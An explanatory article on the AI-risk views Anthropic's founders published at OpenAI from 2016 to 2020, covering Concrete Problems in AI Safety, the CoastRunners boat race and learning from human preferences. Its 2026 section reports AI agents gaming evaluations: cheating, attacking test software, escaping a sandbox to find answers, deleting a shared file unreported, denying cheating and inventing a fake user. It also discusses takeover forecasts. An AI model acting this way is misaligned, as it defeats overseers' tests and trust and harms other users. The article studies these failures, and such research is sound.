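# What Anthropic's founders said publicly about AI risk while at OpenAI, 2016–2020

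## Who were these researchers, and what was the debate about AI risk when they joined it?

Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, was founded in January 2021 by people who had worked at a competitor, OpenAI. Between 2016 and 2020, when most of them worked there, they described publicly how advanced AI could go wrong, in research papers, interviews, a weekly newsletter, testimony to the US Congress and OpenAI's own announcements. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation above $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). The founders' earlier statements therefore record what the heads of one of the world's largest AI companies believed before they had that company to defend. But they did have an employer at the time, and they wrote much of the material with people who did not join Anthropic.

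### The founders and their co-authors

Anthropic has seven or eight co-founders, depending on whether Benjamin Mann is counted. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, names Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, and refers to "our five other co-founders". *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) identifies the five from the same filing as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that people often call Mann a co-founder and that he has been with the company since January 2021, but it leaves him out of the group that will control 50.1% of shareholder votes.

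Anthropic has been inconsistent about who its founders are. Twelve days before the filing, it referred to "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore, but Dario Amodei had said at a Bloomberg event in 2024 that there were seven founders. Daniela Amodei also spoke of seven people moving over from OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Anthropic's web page *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists directors and trustees but no founders. The question hardly matters for the years before 2021, because Mann helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating system of 2020, and left with the others.

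Several of the group came to AI from physics. Dario Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he changed fields because building parts of an intelligence had begun to look like a better way to understand it than studying "the messiness of the brain". He worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, then at Google, and joined OpenAI around July 2016. McCandlish has a doctorate in theoretical physics. Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years. In a filmed conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released, Amodei recalled showing Kaplan one AI result after another until he agreed that the methods were general.

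Olah worked at Google Brain, Google's machine-learning research group, where he was Dario Amodei's main co-author on the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Daniela Amodei had been a congressional staffer and worked at the payments company Stripe. Clark recounts in *About* that he was a technology journalist for publications including The Register and Bloomberg Businessweek.

The table gives each person's position and includes five co-authors who appear repeatedly on the same texts. Some of the dates are less certain than others. Those for McCandlish and Kaplan are based on two short online profiles, NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish* and *Jared Kaplan*, and those for the Amodeis' later titles are based on Contrary Research, an investor research site. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a staff chart published by The Information, lists all seven undisputed founders as leaving OpenAI in 2020.

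| Person | Work at OpenAI | Years there | Relation to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Safety researcher, later vice-president of research | 2016–2020 | Co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | 2018–2020 | Co-founder |
| Jack Clark | Strategy and communications director, later policy director | 2016–2020 | Co-founder |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 2018–2020 | Co-founder |
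| Tom Brown | Researcher, lead engineer on GPT-3 | On OpenAI papers from 2017; left 2020 | Co-founder |
| Jared Kaplan | Researcher on scaling | 2019–2020 | Co-founder |
| Sam McCandlish | Research lead | 2018–2020 | Co-founder |
| Benjamin Mann | Engineer on GPT-3 | Left with the group | Co-founder on some counts |
| Amanda Askell | Policy researcher, a philosopher by training | 2018 to about the end of 2020 | Early employee |
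| Paul Christiano | Safety researcher | 2017–2021 | Not a founder; later a trustee of its oversight trust for a time |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | 2015–2024 | Not a founder; joined in 2024, left in 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher | 2018–2024 | Not a founder |
| Gillian Hadfield | Policy adviser, a professor of law | From 2018 | Not a founder |

Joint authorship limits what a paper can show about one person's views. For example, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers. One of the three went to Anthropic, but none founded it. The paper is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI's policy staff reasoned, but only indirect evidence of what the Amodeis thought.

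### The technology in plain words

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. An engineer chooses a measure of success, called the objective function, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until the program scores well on it. The measure might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets right, or the share of games won by a program that plays the board game Go. Amodei used both examples in an interview with Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*.

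Neural networks are the type of program behind most of the progress in AI in the 2010s. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. Training makes a very large number of small changes to the weights, each in a direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes the finished weights by hand, and they are hard to understand. Olah specialises in interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network is computing internally.

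In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, such as making moves in a video game or controlling a robot's motors, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. It learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring more reward. A language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning in 2017 and on language models by 2020, and the founders' examples changed accordingly, from cleaning robots to machine-written news articles.

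### The debate in 2014–2016

The best-known warnings about AI in these years came from outside machine learning. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, had been writing on the subject since the early 2000s and had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They argued, roughly, that nothing known to science limits machines to human-level ability, and that a system's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it has. In their view, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. If its designers had got the goal slightly wrong, they might then have no chance to correct it.

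Many machine-learning researchers thought worrying about AI risk was a waste of time. The best-remembered line came from Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who by Conn's account compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison implies both that the problem is remote and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. Most of the argument in these years was about how remote the problem was, but the decision about what to do depends on whether useful work is possible. A person can believe that human-level AI is decades away and still think that some of the research should start now.

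Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, watched all four of the White House's public sessions on AI in the summer of 2016. Speakers repeatedly insisted that the talks should keep to short-term issues, but when they described their own research, they kept returning to control, transparency and bias, which are also problems for advanced systems. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute attended one of the sessions and had the same impression. Both had a professional interest in long-term risk, so their account may make the field sound more uniformly dismissive of it than it was. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was already arguing that the danger deserved serious research, and by mid-2017 both OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had safety teams.

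Amodei had come to AI risk through ordinary engineering failures. He told Conn that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers does very well on similar recordings but "performs terribly" on accented or noisy speech. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which nobody had intended and the program could not recognise as offensive. He expected the stakes to rise as reinforcement learning was used to control machinery. Google had just announced that it was using the technique to manage power in its data centres.

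He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking". But he thought that researchers who wanted to know how learning systems fail should, for the time being, study the kinds of system that people were actually building. He wanted to work in a "middle space" between scattered technical papers on particular faults and visionary writing about the far future. This responded to the second half of Ng's comparison. If today's programs already fail in ways that more powerful ones could repeat, researchers have something to work on, however far off human-level AI may be. It left open whether lessons from weak systems would carry over to strong ones, and Yudkowsky's institute doubted that they would.

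A year later, Amodei told Wiblin that he preferred the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) to "superintelligence" because no one knew whether a machine would "rocket past human level".

### OpenAI before and after its Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) lists Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Sam Altman of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Peter Thiel of PayPal among OpenAI's backers. In its 2016 tax filing, which Willison reproduces, the organisation said its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and promised to share its plans and capabilities openly.

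In mid-2017, Amodei would not give Wiblin figures for OpenAI's budget, but he said the main donors were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gave through his foundation, Good Ventures. OpenAI had about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei said that a large share of his colleagues thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI and that most supported safety work, but that they disagreed widely about how much anyone could do at that stage. The wider field was divided over the same question.

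Much of the research was about games. One project, Universe, connected learning programs to a web browser through the pixels on the screen so that they could practise on thousands of online games. Amodei had hoped to use it to test safety by training a program on one racing game, moving it to another, and watching how it misbehaved. The design suited the learning algorithms badly because the many copies of a program could not stay in sync, and by 2017 OpenAI was already moving away from it. A later project used the strategy game Dota 2. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Clark (2018) cited that project as a demonstration of what powerful systems could do, alongside work on keeping such systems "predictable and interpretable".

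In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles issued in the organisation's name without individual signatures. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this economic definition without being conscious or thinking like a human, and while remaining poor at many things people do. OpenAI said it would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told The Next Web (2018) that the laboratory had found many precedents for running a strong technical group but hardly any for an organisation trying to make the long-term effects of its technology go well.

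In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take outside investment. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The company had around 100 staff and planned, for the time being, to develop technology and sell no products. Anthropic's founders therefore had an employer with investors when they made their 2019 and 2020 statements, but not when they made their earlier ones. The Charter remained in place for some years after they left. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles, which mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026).

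### The main statements, 2016–2020

- June 2016: Amodei and Olah, both at Google Brain, publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of Berkeley, Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain.
- 2016 onwards: Clark writes the weekly newsletter *Import AI*. By April 2018 it has more than ten thousand readers, according to the witness biography that the U.S. House of Representatives published.
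- June 2017: Christiano, Brown, Amodei and three DeepMind researchers publish *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a method for training systems on people's judgements.
- July 2017: Amodei discusses the risks of AGI at length with Wiblin.
- February 2018: Clark and Amodei are among the 26 authors of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, then at Oxford, leads with Shahar Avin of Cambridge.
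- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, and nine days later Clark testifies to Congress.
- May 2018: Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI publish *AI and Compute*, on the growth in the amount of calculation behind the largest AI systems.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 and withholds the full version, citing possible misuse. It releases that version in November.
- June 2019: Clark testifies to two House committees, on faked media and on the social effects of AI.
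- July 2019: Askell, Brundage and Hadfield publish *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.
- January 2020: Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and six OpenAI colleagues publish *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, which includes a discussion of misuse and bias. Brown and Mann head the list of 31 authors, and Kaplan, Clark, McCandlish and Dario Amodei are also on it.

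## What did the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" say could go wrong?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. They thought that such accidents have a few general causes, and that researchers could begin studying them through experiments on existing programs. The paper mentions deliberate misuse in one line, in a list of related subjects such as privacy and fairness.

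Three of the six authors, including Amodei and Olah, worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Christiano, who was at Berkeley, did some of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. Amodei and Olah were equal lead authors, and are the only two of the six who later founded Anthropic. Google announced the paper on its research blog on 22 June, and Amodei left for OpenAI within weeks, so the paper shows what he thought before he worked there. The acknowledgements include Kaplan, then still a physicist, and two of OpenAI's founders, Sutskever and Greg Brockman.

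### Where a design can fail

In a conversation with Seth Baum (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016), Amodei recommends asking where in the building of a system things went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, in which case even a perfectly trained system will do harm. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, usually because checking takes a person's time, so the system has to rely on estimates between checks. Even with the right objective, a system can do damage while still learning, or because it learned from too little data or the wrong data.

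Amodei and colleagues divided the ways AI systems could fail into five research problems. Negative side effects and reward hacking come from wrong objectives. Scalable oversight deals with objectives that take too much time or effort to check, and safe exploration and distributional shift concern undesirable behavior during learning. The paper illustrates all five with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

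"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that these problems would grow because of three trends already visible in 2016. Reinforcement learning was letting programs act on their surroundings, whereas earlier programs had only labelled pictures or transcribed speech. Both the programs and their environments were becoming more complex, which left more things to break and more ways to cheat. Engineers were also starting to give software direct control of machinery, and a person may not be able to step in before it does damage.

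### Wrong objectives

Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The objective function doesn't mention the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is quicker than going around. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything in it that matters. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this the problem of negative side effects. An objective that covers only one task gives no weight to the rest of the environment, so the program will disrupt it for even a tiny gain on the task.

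One proposed remedy is to penalise change in general. The robot would maximise R − λ·d(s, s′), where R is the reward for the task, d measures the distance between the present state of the world s and some comparison state s′, and λ sets how heavily change counts. Choosing s′ is difficult. If it is the room's starting state, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including changes other people make. A better choice is the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is already carrying something heavy. Distance is also hard to define, because a spinning fan can count either as a constant feature of the room or as something that never stops changing.

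Amodei and colleagues also suggested learning the penalty from many different tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They proposed penalising influence too, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, measures how much information a program's choice of actions can carry into the future state of the world. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two choices, pressing it or not, so it counts as a single bit. A robot penalised for empowerment might even smash the vase to lose the option of breaking it later.

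An objective can also go wrong through reward hacking, where the program finds an easy solution that satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. In the paper's real example, an evolutionary algorithm was used to design a circuit that would keep time, but the circuit became a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

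"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traced reward hacking to several causes. A cleaning robot can judge an office only through its sensors, so its reward depends on what it perceives and not on how clean the office is. A measure that normally goes along with success can stop doing so when a program optimizes heavily for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If designers reward the robot for using bleach, because clean offices use more of it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Feedback can also distort an objective over time, as when advertising software shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular still. Finally, every reward is computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a chip, and a sufficiently capable program could tamper with it there. The paper described this last possibility as particularly worrying when a person gives the reward, because the program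 would then have a reason to coerce or harm that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested tentative remedies but said a full solution looked very difficult. An ordinary reward function stays fixed while a capable program searches it for weaknesses, so the paper proposed an active one, in which a second program looks for situations that the first program rates highly and a person would rate badly. Designers could also combine several different rewards, which are harder to game all at once, or cap the total reward, although a cap would not stop the robot from closing its eyes.

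### The boat race

Six months later Clark and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, published an example that had arisen by accident. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect racing skill, so they had included the game in an internal set of tests.

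The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Amodei told Wiblin that the targets also gave the boat a burst of speed, so it circled faster.

An example with invented numbers, chosen to match the 20%, shows why circling won. Suppose a game lasts 100 seconds and the course has 25 targets worth 100 points each. A boat that races the course, hits every target and finishes as time runs out scores 2,500 points. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits three targets a lap, for 300 points. If each lap takes 10 seconds, it scores 3,000 points, which is 20% more. Circling scores more whenever a lap takes less than 12 seconds, because the racing boat needs 12 seconds to earn 300 points. Crashes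 only lose the boat time, so if it loses one lap in ten to collisions, it still scores 2,700.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm compares only these totals. Finishing the race adds no points, so circling was the correct answer by the measure the program received. An obvious fix is a bonus for finishing, which must be more than 500 points with these numbers. But if the game lasts 200 seconds, the circling boat scores 6,000 and the bonus must be more than 3,500, so a designer who tested the fix on short games would think it worked.

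DeepMind (2020) used the theory of reward shaping to explain the fault. Reward shaping is the practice of giving a program some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". For the boat, that would mean giving each point on the course a value, from 0 at the start to 2,500 at the finish, and rewarding the boat with the change in value each time it moves. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that circles back to where it began then gets a total reward of zero, because its losses on the way back cancel its gains on the way out. This works for a race because a designer can measure how far along the course a boat is, but it is much harder to measure a robot's progress towards an office that its users will be happy with.

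OpenAI was considering three other remedies: having the program imitate people, who nearly always try to finish the race; having people judge its behaviour as it learns; and training it on many similar games so that it learns a common-sense idea of the goal of racing games. Clark and Amodei pointed out a weakness in the third. A program trained on many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might treat leaving the road as a minor fault in a new setting where it matters a great deal.

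The boat race is a single, harmless case from a video game. It is useful as evidence because experienced researchers chose the objective in good faith, for an ordinary purpose, and did not foresee the result. Amodei told Wiblin that the relationship between a reward and the behaviour it produces is "a very twisted mapping", so that a small change in the reward can cause a large and unexpected change in what the program does.

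### When checking is too expensive

Scalable oversight is the problem of making a system behave well when its designers can check its behaviour against the true objective only occasionally. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but that would make it impractical. In Conn's transcript, Amodei gives the harder example of a concert ticket, which is valuable before the concert but rubbish afterwards.

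A cleaning robot's true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. No one can inspect every training run for hours, so designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The gap between these checks and the true objective makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this through semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives its reward after every attempt. Here it receives the reward for only a small fraction of attempts, but researchers judge it on all of them. A crude program could learn only from the attempts that came with a reward, but it would learn very slowly. A good one would use those rewards to learn which readily available signals predict them, and would improve almost as fast as if it had received every reward. They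 suggested starting with a standard balancing task, with the reward visible in a random 10% of attempts, then moving to Atari games in which the program chooses when to receive its score.

They hoped this would also discourage cheating. If a robot sweeps dirt under the rug, the user's pleased reaction no longer predicts the real reward, so a robot that depends on such predictors would avoid doing it. But the argument holds only if the occasional detailed inspection includes looking under the rug. If the inspector can be fooled too, the robot learns that hiding dirt is rewarded. The following year, Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues explored the idea of learning a reward from people's judgements in experiments.

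### Harm while learning, and in unfamiliar places

A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions without knowing their results. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Safe exploration means learning about an environment without taking actions that cause serious or irreversible damage. Common methods in 2016 explored by choosing some actions at random or by treating unfamiliar actions as promising, and they made no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. Engineers who trained robot helicopters avoided crashes by adding a fixed rule that took over near the ground. That works when a designer can list the dangers in advance, which is unlikely for a program that runs a power grid.

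More general remedies include learning in simulation first, starting from human demonstrations, and judging a program by its worst results as well as its average ones. Engineers can also let the program explore freely only where it can recover from mistakes, such as when a drone is flying high above the ground. Asking a person to approve risky actions raises the problem of oversight again, because there may be too many such actions, or they may happen too fast, for a person to review. Amodei and colleagues said safe exploration was probably the most studied of their five problems, and they added less to it than to the others.

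Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that a system should often still perform well under such conditions, but it put more emphasis on the system detecting when it is performing badly. Some of its authors had seen speech recognisers give wrong transcriptions with high confidence. A medical program with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor checks it.

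One statistical remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. Each example x is weighted by p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common such examples were in training and p\*(x) is how common they are in use. If accented speech makes up 5% of the training recordings and 50% of what users say, each accented recording counts ten times. The method assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same in both settings, which designers cannot test without labelled data from the new setting. It also fails when the training data contain no examples of the new kind. Training on many kinds of data helps, as one of the authors had found with speech recognition. But the system still needs to recognise when a situation is unlike any of them, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

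### Why the authors kept to existing systems

All of these examples are deliberately modest. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote on Google's blog that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He called the five problems minor issues for current systems that would be important for future ones. Amodei and colleagues wrote that much of the public debate had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified objective, for which they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

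"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not rule out the extreme scenarios. Its conclusion calls the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge and recommends an approach to safety that will stay useful as systems become more powerful. Amodei was more direct in interviews. He told Baum, in the conversation that Conn published, that Bostrom's scenarios result when problems like side effects and reward hacking occur in a system more powerful than people. He called his disagreement with those who worried about the long term "more tactical". A researcher working on existing programs can guess at a fault, test the guess, find it partly wrong and try again, and he said that science had gained a great deal from this method.

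A year later he gave Wiblin two more reasons. Writers on AI safety discussed utility functions and incentives so abstractly that he could not see what to do about them, and he suspected that the abstractions hid unexamined assumptions. Machine-learning researchers largely thought that AI safety meant fear of machines rising up against their makers, or worried that talking about it would feed that fear. He wanted problems that applied to systems at every level, from weak to strong. For example, a photo program that mislabels people unlike those in its training data has the same kind of fault as an AGI that learns in a simulation and then breaks things in the real world.

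This approach won over sceptics. According to Conn's transcript, Amodei told Baum that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had said the right people were asking the right questions. Newspapers treated the paper as the work of practical engineers, and people who wanted to work on safety began to contact Amodei. This is Amodei's own account of his paper's reception, and a warm reception does not show that the problems were well chosen. Researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could praise the paper without changing their minds.

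### Did the list leave out the hardest problems?

People who worried about superintelligence had reason to think the five problems left out what they feared most. None of the five is about a system that understands what its designers want but secretly pursues something else. The list also omits systems that resist being switched off, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions in a parenthesis as "an interesting problem in its own right".

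"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions deception only briefly. In one version of its example, the robot hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes. The paper also proposes trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved program would leave alone, so that exploiting one reveals a program's misbehavior. It warns that a sufficiently capable program might recognize the trip wire, avoid it on purpose and go on doing less obvious harm. This warning clearly describes strategic deception, but it is one sentence in a list of remedies, and the paper proposes no research on it.

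Amodei largely accepted the criticism. He told Wiblin that there were "almost certainly" problems specific to very powerful systems, but that he was much less confident that anyone could identify them yet. He preferred to solve the problems people could already see and leave the rest until later, or to others who thought they could identify them. This approach is reasonable if the remaining problems become visible in time to solve them. They may not if a system conceals its faults, and he did not say what researchers should do in that case.

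Other critics thought the paper wasn't about anything new. Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI told him that his safety research was just machine-learning research and that they couldn't see its connection to AGI. Amodei told Wiblin that he would write more papers to show the connection. He said a head start would be very valuable if the connection was real, and that he would have done some useful machine learning and lost little if it wasn't.

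Amodei and colleagues also anticipated the objection that wrong objectives are careless designers' mistakes, to be fixed one at a time. They replied that the same causes, such as a robot's partial view of its surroundings, make the right objective hard to choose in many unrelated tasks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, published in 2022, partly supports them with a theorem about pairs of reward functions, one representing what the designer wants and the other used to train the program. A pair is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the trained reward and lowers the wanted one. When a program may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards that rank behaviours differently are always hackable, unless one of them scores every behaviour the same. Care alone therefore cannot make an imperfect objective completely safe. However, the theorem does not show that a program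 in training will find the harmful behaviour, and safe pairs do exist when designers restrict the program to a limited set of behaviours.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Ten years later, developers of the most capable systems still have not eliminated reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's pages with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

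| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Rates for Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a particular model. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to see whether agents would cheat, so the rates do not show how often the same models cheat in everyday use. The company also defines reward hacking more broadly than the 2016 paper did. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not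 report it. This is closer to what the 2016 paper called a negative side effect, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found cheating in all five models it examined a few months earlier, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and some attacked the software that ran the test. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. In July, InternetUA reports, a group of OpenAI agents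 escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. The 2016 paper had described tampering with the place where the score is kept as something a capable program could do in principle.

These results also bear on deception, which is missing from the paper's five problems. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often the reasoning they wrote while working did not mention it either. AISI does not infer that the models meant to deceive, since some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a supervisor who relies on a model's own account will miss much of the cheating. Researchers can now study deception, or something with the same effect, in existing systems, as Amodei had wanted for the other five problems.

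Christiano, a co-author of the paper, now links reward hacking to catastrophe much more directly than the paper did. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Field (2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, argued that training rewards systems for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano cited a British test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site, then invented a supportive user to persuade the person in charge to accept it.

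He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in control and people could no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He also told the audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them, using the word he and his co-authors had applied to spilled water and bleach. The cheating rates do not establish his forecast, because deleting a file to finish a task falls far short of seizing control. The forecast also depends on how quickly AI improves and whether developers slow down.

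The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with Christiano's view, because he expects progress of that kind. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

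## What safety work did they say could already be done?

In mid-2017, many of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and he was trying to change their minds. Researchers couldn't experiment on an AGI because nobody could build one. Amodei told Wiblin that the usual scientific answer was a "short term bridge". He said researchers should look for a problem in a present-day system that resembles the one they fear in a future system, and test their ideas on the present-day problem.

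He wanted "a thread running from long term to short term things". His example was reinforcement learning, a general method that covers both a program that walks across a grid and one that plays Go. He thought safety research could work the same way, with researchers updating their techniques as systems became more powerful. Short-term and long-term safety would then no longer compete for people's time.

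Amodei also wanted experiments. He told Wiblin that long chains of reasoning easily lose touch with reality, and that he was "pretty suspicious" of any work without an "empirical feedback loop" because people fool themselves so easily. He was thinking of formal, mathematical research like MIRI's, though he allowed that some of it might be productive. He accepted that work on current systems might not generalise. An experiment can show that an idea fails on a current system, but it can't show that an idea that works there will work on a far more capable one.

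### Learning a goal from people's choices

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. One of Amodei's examples was a personal assistant that makes someone's life easier without passing their private information to their boss. In June 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* described a way to replace a hand-written reward with one that a program learns from people. Christiano, Amodei and Brown worked on the paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Brown then moved to Google Brain. He and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and Leike joined it in 2024.

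The method has three parts, which run at the same time. A program acts in a game or simulation. Occasionally, a person watches two one- or two-second clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward this model assigns, and the next clips come from its new behaviour.

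The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' points to predict who will win. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. They trained several reward models and mostly asked people about clips on which those models disagreed.

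In the best-known result, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices that a person made in less than an hour. The robot meanwhile practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but it produced less elegant backflips.

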